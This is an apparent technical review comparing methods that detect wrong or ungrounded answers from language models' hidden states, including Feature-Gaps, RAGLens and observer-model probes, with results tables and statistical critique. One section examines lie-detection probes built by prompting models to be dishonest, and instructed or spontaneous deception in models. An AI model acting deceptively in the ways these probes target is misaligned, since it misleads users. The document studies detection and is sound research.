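The model reads the same answer each time, so any difference between its hidden states must come from the prompt. For example $i$ and layer $\ell$, the difference is

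$$m_i^\ell = h_i^\ell(\text{first prompt}) - h_i^\ell(\text{second prompt}).$$

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives one candidate direction $v^\ell$ at each layer, the direction along which the differences vary most.

Bakman and colleagues choose a layer separately for each feature. At each layer, they average the hidden states over the tokens of each answer and take the dot product with $v^\ell$. They then use the correctness labels to compute the PRR of these dot products and keep the layer with the highest PRR. Finally, they fit one weight per feature to the same labels.

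| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Honesty and reliance directions | questions, texts and the model's own answers |
| Comprehension direction | the same, plus gold answers |
| Choice of three layers | right-or-wrong labels |
| Three weights | right-or-wrong labels |
| Scoring a new answer | only the model's hidden states |

The honesty and reliance directions don't need labels, so one could fit them on thousands of unlabelled questions, which might make them steadier. Bakman and colleagues instead use the same 256 examples for every step. Counting only the three weights also understates the method's freedom to fit the data, because the method chooses a layer for each feature. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so there are 32,768 possible combinations for the three features.

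Scoring a new answer adds only three dot products, a negligible cost. The contrasting prompts play no part once the directions are fixed.

### The recipe's origin in representation engineering

The method comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*. They proposed studying language models from the top down, starting with a high-level concept and looking for it in the hidden states, instead of building an explanation from individual neurons and circuits. Their basic technique, linear artificial tomography, is named after and modelled on brain imaging. Researchers give the model inputs that should bring out a concept, record its internal activity and fit a linear model to it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the technique foundational.

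To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and preceded them with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, such as "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Between 5 and 128 pairs of inputs are typically enough. Using the resulting direction, they could identify which instruction preceded a new example more than 90% of the time. Subtracting the direction from the hidden states also made a model answer that the highest mountain is in the United States, instead of its usual answer, the Himalayas. Adding it made a model answer honestly even though the prompt told it to lie.

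Zou and colleagues reverse the order of subtraction in every other pair before running PCA, which matters for Feature-Gaps. Suppose four differences in two dimensions are (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 2) and (3, −2), where the shared 3 is the effect of the instruction. PCA software normally begins by subtracting the average, here (3, 0). This removes the shared effect, so PCA returns the direction (0, 1). Reversing every other pair changes the differences to (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, 2) and (−3, 2), and PCA then returns (1, 0), the direction of the instruction's effect.

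The published formula for Feature-Gaps always subtracts in the same order and doesn't specify whether PCA removes the average difference. If it does, the "honesty" direction is the one along which the instruction's effect varies most from question to question. It might still help separate right answers from wrong ones, but calling it honesty would be harder to justify.

Zou and colleagues also warn that a small share of runs can do much worse than average, because a few randomly chosen examples may share a superficial trait that dominates the first principal component. Similarly, Bakman and colleagues find that the best of their three features changes with the model and the dataset, which they attribute to the small number of examples.

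To predict whether an answer was correct, Zou and colleagues asked the model to consider the answer's correctness and read the hidden state at the end of that request, rather than using the honesty contrast. One of their tests, RACE, consists of multiple-choice questions about a supplied article. Using directions from three examples, without their labels, they picked the right answer 45.9%, 62.9% and 72.1% of the time with Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Ordinary prompting with examples gave 46.2%, 50.0% and 52.4%. A correctness direction like this would be a natural fourth feature for Feature-Gaps, or a rival to it, but Bakman and colleagues didn't test one.

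### Scoring one answer

Suppose the fitted honesty direction is $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ in a toy model with three numbers per hidden state, and the average hidden state over the answer "thirty days" is $(0.5, -1, 2)$ at the honesty layer. The honesty feature is their dot product, $0.3 + 0 + 1.6 = 1.9$. The other two features are computed the same way at their own layers. With invented weights of 0.5 for honesty, 1.0 for reliance and 1.5 for comprehension, three possible answers about the tenant's notice period might score as follows.

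| Answer | Honesty | Reliance | Comprehension | Weighted sum | Estimated chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thirty", from memory | 1.9 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| "ninety", the landlord's period | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| "sixty", correct | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.75 | 0.98 |

The last column is $\sigma$ of the weighted sum. A system that withholds its least certain answers first would withhold "thirty", then "ninety". Only the comprehension feature clearly separates the misreading from the correct answer, so if that direction failed, the system would not withhold "ninety".

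### A logistic regression with three inputs

In the derivation, feature $i$ has strength $\alpha_i$ in the actual model and $\beta_i$ in the ideal one. The dot products stand in for $\alpha_i$. Nothing in the data reveals $\beta_i$, so Bakman and colleagues assume that $\beta_i = w_i\alpha_i$, with one constant $w_i$ per feature. The difference between the two hidden states is then

$$\sum_i (\beta_i - \alpha_i)\,v_i = \sum_i (w_i - 1)\,\alpha_i v_i.$$

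The bound concerns the length of this vector. The method doesn't compute the length. It uses the sum $s = \sum_i (w_i-1)\alpha_i$ and chooses the $w_i$ to minimise the cross-entropy between the predictions and the correctness labels. Write $u_i = w_i - 1$, and let $c_k$ be 1 if answer $k$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The quantity to minimise is

$$-\sum_k \Big[c_k \ln \sigma(s_k) + (1-c_k)\ln\big(1-\sigma(s_k)\big)\Big], \qquad s_k = u_1\alpha_{1k} + u_2\alpha_{2k} + u_3\alpha_{3k}.$$

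This is logistic regression with three inputs. Each $u_i$ can be any number, so the assumption about $\beta_i$ doesn't restrict the fit, and the weights would be the same without the idea of an ideal model. The paper counts only three trained parameters, so there seems to be no intercept. Without one, the regression gives a 50% chance of being right to any answer whose three dot products are all zero, whatever the model's overall accuracy.

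Taken literally, the assumption also implies that the most honest answers have the largest gaps. If the ideal model's honesty is always 1.5 times the actual model's, for example, the gap is half the actual honesty. In the lease example, the weights of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 correspond to $w = (1.5, 2, 2.5)$. If the three directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the length of the difference vector is 1.12 for "thirty", 1.38 for "ninety" and 2.27 for "sixty". A system that used this length as its estimate of uncertainty would withhold "sixty", the correct answer, first.

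The same score would make more sense if we instead assume that the ideal model has a fixed level $\beta_i$ of each feature and the actual model falls short of it by $\beta_i - \alpha_i$. The weighted sum of the shortfalls is then $\sum_i u_i\beta_i - \sum_i u_i\alpha_i$. The first sum is a constant, so the answers are ranked exactly as they are by the regression. On this reading the word "gap" is fair, but the ideal levels don't affect the ranking. Feature-Gaps is then a small supervised classifier whose inputs are motivated by the theory, and its performance has to be judged by experiment.

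### Results on three models and three datasets

Bakman and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 samples from each of Qasper, HotpotQA and NarrativeQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the answers after seeing the text, the question and the gold answers. It was instructed to accept an answer that was accurate according to the text, even if it was not among the gold answers, and to reject one that the text contradicted. The labels therefore measure mostly correctness and partly groundedness.

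Every supervised method used 256 labelled answers, and the sampling methods drew five answers per question. The table gives PRR and then AUROC, both multiplied by 100. The last column shows the method with the highest PRR among those that use no labels from these datasets. Two of these methods, kernel language entropy (KLE) and eccentricity, measure how similar the sampled answers are to one another.

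| Model and dataset | Feature-Gaps | SAPLMA | Best method without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qasper | 64.9 / 75.3 | 59.9 / 74.7 | SAR, 53.9 / 71.9 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 66.6 / 78.0 | 53.0 / 72.8 | SAR, 53.5 / 71.7 |
| Llama, NarrativeQA | 59.7 / 74.0 | 47.3 / 67.5 | SAR, 59.7 / 75.2 |
| Mistral, Qasper | 59.7 / 75.9 | 44.4 / 69.1 | SAR, 54.9 / 71.3 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 54.2 / 71.4 | 53.2 / 73.3 | KLE, 45.8 / 71.9 |
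| Mistral, NarrativeQA | 38.5 / 65.1 | 53.8 / 71.3 | eccentricity, 55.5 / 76.3 |
| Qwen, Qasper | 58.5 / 73.3 | 59.1 / 75.2 | SAR, 45.1 / 67.4 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 62.6 / 76.1 | 57.9 / 76.2 | MiniCheck, 48.3 / 71.7 |
| Qwen, NarrativeQA | 51.0 / 70.7 | 45.1 / 68.8 | SAR, 48.5 / 69.0 |

Lookback Lens has results only for HotpotQA, where its PRR was 53.3 for Llama, 52.2 for Mistral and 60.0 for Qwen. The other datasets have longer texts, and extracting all the attention weights for them exhausted the memory of eight 40-gigabyte A100 GPUs. This memory requirement is a practical reason to use a few hidden states instead.

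Feature-Gaps has the highest PRR in six of the nine rows and ties for it in a seventh. The abstract's "13-point" improvement is the Llama result on HotpotQA, where Feature-Gaps scores 66.6 and SAR scores 53.5. The method has the highest AUROC in only four rows. Its average advantage over SAPLMA is 4.7 points of PRR but 1.2 points of AUROC.

Bakman and colleagues state that their method ranks first or second on both measures for every model and dataset except Mistral on NarrativeQA. Their table shows another exception, Mistral on HotpotQA, where the method's AUROC of 71.4 is very slightly below those of SAPLMA and KLE and equal to that of Lookback Lens.

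On NarrativeQA, Feature-Gaps had a PRR of 38.5, worse than eight of the ten rival methods that ran on those answers, including plain perplexity at 43.0. Bakman and colleagues point to Mistral's limit of 32,000 tokens, which some of the stories exceed, and add that the model may become unreliable well before that limit. But SAPLMA scored 53.8 using the same model's hidden states on the same dataset, so those states evidently contained a usable signal that the three directions did not capture.

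### How much of the lead could be chance

The tables have no error margins, but one can estimate them. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the usual formula gives a standard error of just under 2 points for an AUROC of 75. The range from random to perfect is twice as wide for PRR as for AUROC, so the standard error for PRR should be about twice as large, or roughly 3.5 points. This is consistent with *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), where the margins on PRR for a Mistral model are mostly one to three times those on AUROC.

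Two methods tested on the same answers tend to make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the error in the difference between their scores. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference also has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a lead of less than 7 points in a single row could easily be luck. Feature-Gaps leads the strongest rival by more than that only for Llama on HotpotQA, where its lead is 13 points. Its 17-point deficit for Mistral on NarrativeQA also exceeds 7 points.

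Comparing Feature-Gaps with the strongest rival, chosen after seeing the results, is a harsh test. Against SAPLMA alone, Feature-Gaps is ahead by more than 12 points in three rows and behind by 15 in one. The nine differences average 4.7 points with a standard error of about 3, which is weak evidence of a general advantage over SAPLMA. The evidence of an advantage over SAR, the best label-free method on average, is stronger, with a mean lead of 8.5 points and a standard error of about 4. These figures are rough because the nine rows share three datasets and three models and so are not independent.

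None of this accounts for chance in the selection of the 256 examples used for the fit. Llama's PRR on NarrativeQA was 57.5 with 64 labels, 63.2 with 128 and 59.7 with 256. More labels should not make a method worse, so differences of a few points are probably noise from the fitting and the small test set.

As of early December 2026, no other research group appears to have published a comparison that includes Feature-Gaps, even though its code is public. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) cites it in a survey of uncertainty methods, but the paper's experiment compares other estimators.

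### With 64 labels

Labels are scarce here, and Bakman and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer. They write that with 64 labelled answers their method is still substantially stronger than the baselines. The table compares the method's PRR with that of perplexity, which needs no labels.

| Model and dataset | 64 labels | 128 labels | 256 labels | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qasper | 64.4 | 63.2 | 64.9 | 47.7 |
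| Llama, HotpotQA | 57.0 | 62.0 | 66.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama, NarrativeQA | 57.5 | 63.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| Mistral, Qasper | 38.3 | 52.2 | 59.5 | 51.2 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 49.5 | 55.2 | 54.2 | 28.8 |
| Mistral, NarrativeQA | 39.4 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 43.0 |
| Qwen, Qasper | 41.1 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 42.7 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 60.5 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 27.9 |
| Qwen, NarrativeQA | 37.2 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 42.3 |

With 64 labels, Feature-Gaps is below perplexity in five of the nine rows. Two of the shortfalls are too small to be meaningful, but the claim in the text is still wrong. The method matches or beats perplexity on HotpotQA for all three models and on Qasper for Llama, but someone with only 64 labels couldn't know in advance whether it would do so for their own model and dataset. With 128 labels it falls below perplexity only for Mistral on NarrativeQA, so about a hundred labelled answers looks like a realistic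 minimum.

### Single features and other directions

Bakman and colleagues also tested each feature alone. The figures are PRR.

| Model and dataset | Honesty | Context reliance | Comprehension | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qasper | 62.0 | 43.6 | 59.6 | 64.9 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 57.7 | 38.8 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| Llama, NarrativeQA | 56.7 | −16.9 | 52.2 | 59.7 |
| Mistral, Qasper | 51.4 | 60.7 | 27.4 | 59.6 |
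| Mistral, HotpotQA | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
| Mistral, NarrativeQA | 37.3 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 38.5 |
| Qwen, Qasper | 52.9 | 42.5 | 33.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 35.1 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| Qwen, NarrativeQA | 44.2 | 48.0 | 56.9 | 51.0 |

Combining the features scores only 0.6 points higher on average than using the best single feature in each case. But the best feature varies, and the combination works without having to guess it in advance. Honesty, the strongest feature overall, averages 50, while the combination averages 57. This supports Bakman and colleagues' view that combining features mainly evens out fluctuations between them.

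Context reliance scored −16.9, which means that withholding the answers that appeared to rely least on the text did worse than withholding answers at random. This is strange because the layer was chosen for having the highest PRR on labelled answers. Either that choice overfitted the small sample, or the direction had the wrong sign, since PCA doesn't determine which way a direction points. Zou and colleagues use labels to choose the sign. In Feature-Gaps, a negative weight could correct a wrong sign, which may be why the combination still reached 59.7.

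The comprehension feature does best on HotpotQA for Llama and Qwen. HotpotQA answers are typically short phrases, and the comprehension contrast amounts to stating the answer at the end of the text, so the direction may partly detect whether the model has an explicit answer phrase to copy. The feature is much weaker for Mistral and Qwen on Qasper, where questions often need a longer answer.

Several other experiments replace only the directions. The table shows the PRR averaged over all nine combinations of model and dataset.

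| Directions | Average PRR | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Three random directions | 17 | 4 to 35 |
| PCA on ordinary prompts, no contrast | 17 | −4 to 37 |
| PCA on the first prompt of each pair only | 36 | −4 to 47 |
| PCA on the second prompt of each pair only | 40 | 2 to 61 |
| Mean difference between right and wrong answers | 49 | 37 to 57 |
| Feature-Gaps | 57 | 39 to 67 |

Random directions score above zero because a hidden state contains so much information about an answer that almost any projection picks up some of it. For Llama on Qasper, they reached 34.5, over half of Feature-Gaps' 64.9, but the contrasting prompts clearly still add a lot.

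The most serious competitor to Feature-Gaps is the mean difference, which applies Lavi and colleagues' subtraction to right and wrong answers. It does worse than Feature-Gaps in eight of nine cases, but this could be partly because it uses one direction, while Feature-Gaps uses a fitted combination of three. A fairer test of the theory would use three contrasts unrelated to reliability, such as formal against casual or brief against wordy. If those did nearly as well, the choice of features would matter less than having several stable directions to combine.

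### Transfer between datasets

Bakman and colleagues fitted Feature-Gaps and SAPLMA on each dataset and tested them on the others. Feature-Gaps transferred better, as one would expect from the sizes of the two classifiers alone. SAPLMA's network has about a million weights to fit from 256 labels, while Feature-Gaps has three weights to fit and three layers to choose, and two of its directions don't depend on the labels.

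The comparison covers only these two supervised methods, and the mean-difference direction would have been a stronger baseline. A label-free method such as SAR doesn't need to transfer between datasets, so users whose labels come from a different dataset would mainly want to know whether Feature-Gaps still beats it on their own data. The three datasets also share a prompt format and a judge, so the experiment tests only a change in the kind of document. A different prompt or a different definition of a correct answer could also shift the hidden states.

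### Honest mistakes and instructed lies

A model that misreads the lease and answers "ninety" has made an honest mistake, so a feature defined as avoiding intentional lies should have nothing to detect. Zou and colleagues likewise divide false statements into dishonesty, where a model misreports what it believes, and capability failures, where it reports a wrong belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows or believes to be false, which excludes hallucinations.

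Bakman and colleagues justify the honesty feature with the example of sycophancy, in which a model makes something up to agree with the user. But the questions in Qasper, HotpotQA and NarrativeQA are plain requests for information that offer little reason to flatter anyone, so most errors on them should be honest mistakes. Honesty is still the best single feature in five of the nine cases above, so its direction must reflect something besides an intention to deceive.

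The way it is fitted makes this more puzzling. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the label "the model lied", when both instructions are equally common:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big],$$

where each $d$ is the rate of lying under that instruction. If the model always obeys, the two labels agree every time. In Feature-Gaps, the model rereads one fixed answer under both instructions. If a share $e$ of those answers is wrong, it is the same share under both, and the instruction agrees with wrongness at a rate of $\tfrac12[(1-e)+e] = \tfrac12$. The contrast by itself contains no information about which answers are wrong.

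Any connection with correctness must therefore come from the model. Its hidden state when told to lie would have to resemble its hidden state when it makes ordinary errors. The results suggest that it does to some extent. The honesty direction alone averages a PRR of 50, while three random directions average 17, even when labels are used to choose their layers and weights.

Earlier work gives some informal support for such an overlap. Zou and colleagues made a lie detector by summing their honesty scores over a model's middle 20 layers. They observed that it also responded to hallucinations and misleading statements, but gave only examples and no error rate. The detector also responded when a lie was only being considered. In a story about a student who could claim a better grade, it flagged the words "say that I did better", which are not a lie.

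Other researchers have found that probes fitted on instructions to be honest or deceptive can detect the instruction and little else. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, such probes did not consistently rank a model's actual lies in a game above its honest answers. They could still distinguish the two instructions when the response stated nothing that could be true or false. A high AUROC for telling instructions apart is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects lies, let alone mistakes.

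*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses a contrast similar to the one in Feature-Gaps, pairing the same factual statement with an honest or a dishonest system prompt. It leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the..." but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. This is meant to capture intent and exclude factual truth. Feature-Gaps averages over the whole answer, including the words that make it right or wrong, which may be why its direction carries some information about correctness.

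The "Be a liar" prompt should make a false answer more probable to the model and a correct one less probable. Much of the difference between the hidden states under the two prompts could therefore reflect how probable the answer is given the prompt. On a new question, the honesty score would then partly measure how much probability the model assigns to its own answer, which is close to what perplexity measures. A correlation between the two scores would test this, but Bakman and colleagues' tables don't include one. The model is also told to give "unfactual information", so the direction may contain something about factual truth as well as intent.

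Benchmarks for lie detectors can't answer the question, because the better ones deliberately exclude honest mistakes. *Did you lie?* (2026) keeps only questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that a false answer under a lying prompt probably contradicts what the model believes. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks often confuse a lack of knowledge with deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) derives separate directions for lies a model tells on instruction and lies it tells because the situation rewards them. For an error detector, the missing experiment would compare the honesty score on correct answers, instructed lies and ordinary misreadings of the same texts.

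PCA may be a weak point too. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) used nearly the same method on 200 pairs of prompts that told a model either to lie or to tell the truth. The resulting direction separated every pair, but these were the same pairs used to find it, and the prompts were as simple as asking for the capital of France. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that PCA revealed a boundary between truth and deception on curated statements but failed on more complex datasets, and questions about scientific papers and whole stories are very different from curated statements.

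These doubts are more about the feature's name than its usefulness. The regression uses the labels to set the honesty score's weight, so the score could still be useful even if the direction actually measures confidence. But the name could mislead someone trying to explain an error. They might conclude from a low honesty score that a model deceived the tenant when it had only misread the lease.

Contrasts could also change the material instead of the instruction. *U-Space* (2026) builds pairs of matched prompts in which only one prompt is ambiguous, lacks information or contains conflicting evidence, and neither uses words for uncertainty. For the lease, that would mean comparing hidden states for versions with and without the notice clause. The directions for the three problems overlap considerably, with cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65, so a direction fitted to one problem would often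 respond to another. But each contrast reproduces a situation in which a model might answer unreliably, and none requires telling the model to lie.

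## Detectors trained on thousands of labelled responses

Feature-Gaps uses 256 labelled answers to weight three features that its designers chose in advance. With more labels, a method can also use the data to select its features. RAGTruth's training split is large enough for this, with 15,090 annotated responses.

Two detectors use that split. RAGLens selects a thousand features from a dictionary of more than a hundred thousand. Grounding Probes fit a single direction in the hidden states of a model that did not write the answer. Both try to detect ungrounded responses, meaning those with at least one part that the supplied text does not support.

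### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the hidden state $h$ into a list of numbers $z$, one for each dictionary entry and nearly all of them zero. A decoder then computes $\hat h = b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $b$ is a constant vector. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective:

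$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h - b - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\,\big].$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of $h$, and the second penalises using many directions at once. Some SAEs drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries in $z$. Training requires a lot of text to run the model on, but no labels.

Sparsity also helps when several combinations of features could make up the same hidden state, because training an SAE favours the combination with the fewest directions. That combination may not be the one the model uses, since the training objective rewards compact reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the recovery of a model's actual features as a separate question.

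### How RAGLens chooses and combines features

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built RAGLens on public SAEs where they could find them. The one for Llama 2 7B reads a middle layer, has 131,072 directions and keeps 192 of them at each token. The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the model over the passages, the question and the finished response, and encode the hidden state at each response token.
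2. For each direction $k$, keep its highest value anywhere in the response, $\bar z_k = \max_t z_{t,k}$.
3. Rank the directions by how much information $\bar z_k$ carries about the label, and keep the top 1,000.
4. Fit a model that adds up one curve per feature, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_k f_k(\bar z_k)$, where $p$ is the probability that the response contains something unsupported.

Taking a feature's maximum over all the tokens in a response, instead of its average, keeps an error in a single word from being diluted. If a feature has the value 6 at a number the model made up and 0 at the other 149 tokens, its average is 0.04 but its maximum is 6.

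Step 3 ranks features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the label. In a made-up example, a feature is active in 30 of 100 unsupported responses and 5 of 100 supported ones. The label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing whether the feature is active removes about 0.085 bits on average. The final model combines a thousand features, so no single one has to be decisive.

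Each curve $f_k$ is a step function with up to 32 steps, so it can stay flat until a feature reaches some level, which a logistic regression can't express. The curves gave an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama 2 7B on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, compared with 0.85 for a logistic regression on the same features. Using the last token instead of the maximum gave 0.81.

To support using the maximum, Xiong and colleagues also prove that, for a rarely active feature, the information in the maximum grows in proportion to the length of the response. The theorem assumes that the feature is exactly zero on most tokens and that tokens are independent. But SAE values from before the step that sets most of them to zero worked better on all three datasets than values from after it, so the theorem doesn't explain the best version of the features.

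The table gives AUROCs for detecting unsupported responses when each model reads its own responses. Dolly is a second set of human-labelled responses, written from documents that annotators had checked for accuracy.

| Responses | RAGLens | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.75 (ReDeEP) |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.90 | 0.85 (ITI, which probes attention heads) |
| Dolly, Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.79 (ReDeEP) |
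| Dolly, Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.84 (ReDeEP) |

These are large gains in three of the four rows, but the comparison doesn't show that SAEs produced them. RAGLens fits a thousand curves to the labels, while ReDeEP uses labels only to choose a few heads and layers and set their weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing an SAE-based classifier with one that gets the original hidden states and the same supervision. Xiong and colleagues ran this test in an appendix, replacing the SAE features with the raw numbers in the hidden state and changing nothing else. The raw numbers did about as well when many features were kept, but their accuracy fell faster as fewer were kept, especially on two datasets that each cover a single task. The SAE therefore makes the detector more compact and easier to inspect, but the extra accuracy seems to come mostly from the labels and the procedure.

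### What the selected features respond to

To describe a feature, Xiong and colleagues showed GPT-5 the feature's value at each token of 24 responses and asked for a summary. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the source gives no age. GPT-5 then predicted this feature's strength in 24 new cases from the description alone, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual values. Another feature responds to important words that the source does support, and a high value lowers the estimated risk.

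Other features seem more specific to the benchmark. One in Llama 2 13B responds to the phrase "outdoor seating", and another to wrong opening hours and ratings. RAGTruth includes many descriptions of local businesses, where models presumably often invent such details. A feature that flags outdoor seating helps on that benchmark but would not help detect errors in answers about a lease.

Edits to the source text give better evidence that at least one feature tracks whether the text supports the answer. A summary of a news story said that eligibility for a medal began on January 1, 2021, although the story gave no year. A feature for precise, unsupported numbers was strongly active on the date. When Xiong and colleagues changed the story to give the year as 2023, the feature stayed active, and when they changed it to 2021, the activity dropped. In a question about making candy, the feature's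 activity also dropped when they removed the passages, though the temperature in the answer was still wrong. The feature seems to respond to a mismatch with the text rather than to falsehood in general. Xiong and colleagues published one such example for each of RAGTruth's three tasks.

They also changed the age-and-date feature while the model was writing. After the words "at the age of", the model wrote "30" when the feature's value was strongly negative and "an unspecified age" when it was strongly positive. So the feature accompanies invented numbers but doesn't cause them. It acts more like a warning that is normally too weak to change the output. Slobodkin and colleagues interpreted the trace of unanswerability in their models' hidden states the same way. This is also a case study, with two prompts for this feature.

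### Using the detections to correct answers

Because the detector adds its curves together, one can trace a high score back to particular features and the tokens where they peaked. Xiong and colleagues used this to have Llama 2 7B revise 450 of its own RAGTruth responses. They told the model that its output contained unsupported content and, in one of two versions of the feedback, also listed the suspect phrases. The table shows the share of responses that still contained unsupported content, as judged by three language models and two human annotators.

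| Judge | Original | Warning only | Warning with phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| Humans, 45 responses | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

Every judge found an improvement, and naming the phrases helped more than the bare warning. But most of the bad responses stayed bad, and the judges' estimates of the original rate differ by far more than the feedback changed it. The human figures correspond to 32 bad responses out of 45 originally, 28 after the bare warning and 25 after the phrases were named. The experiment didn't include a version with randomly chosen phrases, which would show how much of the benefit comes from RAGLens finding the right ones.

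### Whether SAE features carry over to new data

If an SAE found a feature that meant "the text doesn't contain this", the same feature should work on any dataset. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, using an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and public SAEs with about 131,000 features. They looked for single features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in a set of 2,000 from SQuAD 2.0, and fitted an ordinary linear probe on the same questions for comparison.

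On SQuAD 2.0, the best features reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and the probe about 0.9. Both gave erratic results on other datasets. A few features matched the probe on a similar set of passage questions, and several did well on equations with a missing variable, but the features did badly on yes-or-no questions about passages. The probe did badly on questions about celebrities, and its results on other datasets varied a lot with the random choice of training questions.

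Every dataset had good features, with accuracies above 80%, but they were not the ones found by searching on SQuAD 2.0. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues suggest that one cause is feature splitting, in which an SAE divides a broad concept among several narrower directions, so that a search on one dataset finds the direction that fits that dataset.

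The celebrity test is questionable for contextual question answering. Its prompts mention a famous or invented person and ask for their age, which the text never gives. "Answerable" means that the model may have learned the answer in training. A direction in the hidden states that detects when a passage lacks the answer should therefore fail this test.

RAGLens keeps a thousand features, which could make it less dependent on finding the right one, but how well it transferred still varied with the training data. The figures are AUROCs for Llama 2 7B. AggreFact contains summaries written by older models, and TofuEval contains summaries of meetings.

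| Fitted on | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

A detector that uses a dictionary of features still needs varied labels. The one fitted on RAGTruth did almost as well on the other two sets, while the one fitted on AggreFact was close to guessing on RAGTruth. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to RAGTruth's mix of tasks. Within RAGTruth, a detector fitted on summaries reached 0.83 on question answering, but one fitted on business descriptions reached only 0.54 on summaries.

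### Reading an answer that another model wrote

ReDeEP and LUMINA score an answer from the internals of the model that wrote it, which rules out models available only through an interface. Rathmayr and colleagues give the finished passages, question and response to a separate open-weight model, which they call the observer. The observer reads them once and writes nothing. A Grounding Probe then works as follows:

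1. Take the observer's hidden states at a layer near the middle, for the response tokens only, and average them.
2. Rescale each of the 2,048 to 5,120 numbers by its mean and spread in the training data.
3. Use PCA to reduce them to 512 components.
4. Apply a logistic regression that outputs the probability that the response contains something unsupported.

All the steps before the final $\sigma$ are linear, so at test time they reduce to one dot product with the averaged hidden state. Running the observer takes 60 to 198 milliseconds on one A100 graphics processor, depending on the observer's size.

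With an average and a linear classifier, AUROC on RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses was 0.879 for an observer with 3 billion parameters and 0.894 for one with 14 billion. RAGLens uses a maximum, a dictionary and a thousand curves, and its AUROC is almost the same, at 0.881, when Llama 2 7B reads responses from all of RAGTruth's models.

The choice of tokens matters more than the choice of classifier. In cross-validation on 5,000 training responses, averaging hidden states over the whole response gave 0.73 to 0.80, while using only its second-to-last token gave 0.63 to 0.70. The last token before the response gave 0.52, so the signal apparently forms only as the observer reads the response. That 0.52 is surprisingly low, because the observer has already processed the task by then, and some kinds of task produce far more errors than others.

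Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer model whether any part of the response was unsupported, and ranked the responses by the probability of "yes". This gave AUROCs from 0.418 to 0.728, and probing the same model scored at least 0.166 higher. They conclude that the hidden state carries information that the model's answer does not, and Xiong and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from a similar test. Both comparisons favour the probes, which were trained on thousands of labels, while the models being questioned were given none. Rathmayr and colleagues also used a single untuned prompt, and the AUROC below 0.5 suggests that it did not work properly on Llama 3.1 8B.

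LettuceDetect, an earlier detector by two of the same researchers, is a fairer comparison. It is a text encoder fine-tuned on the same annotations to mark unsupported words. Its larger version has an AUROC of 0.864, only 0.03 below the best probe. Averaging the two detectors' scores raises the AUROC to 0.924, which suggests that they miss different errors.

### Task, length and rare errors

The pooled figures overstate how well the probe separates supported from unsupported responses within a task. The share of unsupported responses ranges from 17.8% to 64.3% across RAGTruth's three tasks, so a score based only on the task would have an AUROC of about 0.73. The best probe's AUROC falls from 0.894 to 0.859 when it is measured within each task and then averaged. On question answering, the four observers reach AUROCs of 0.858 to 0.870.

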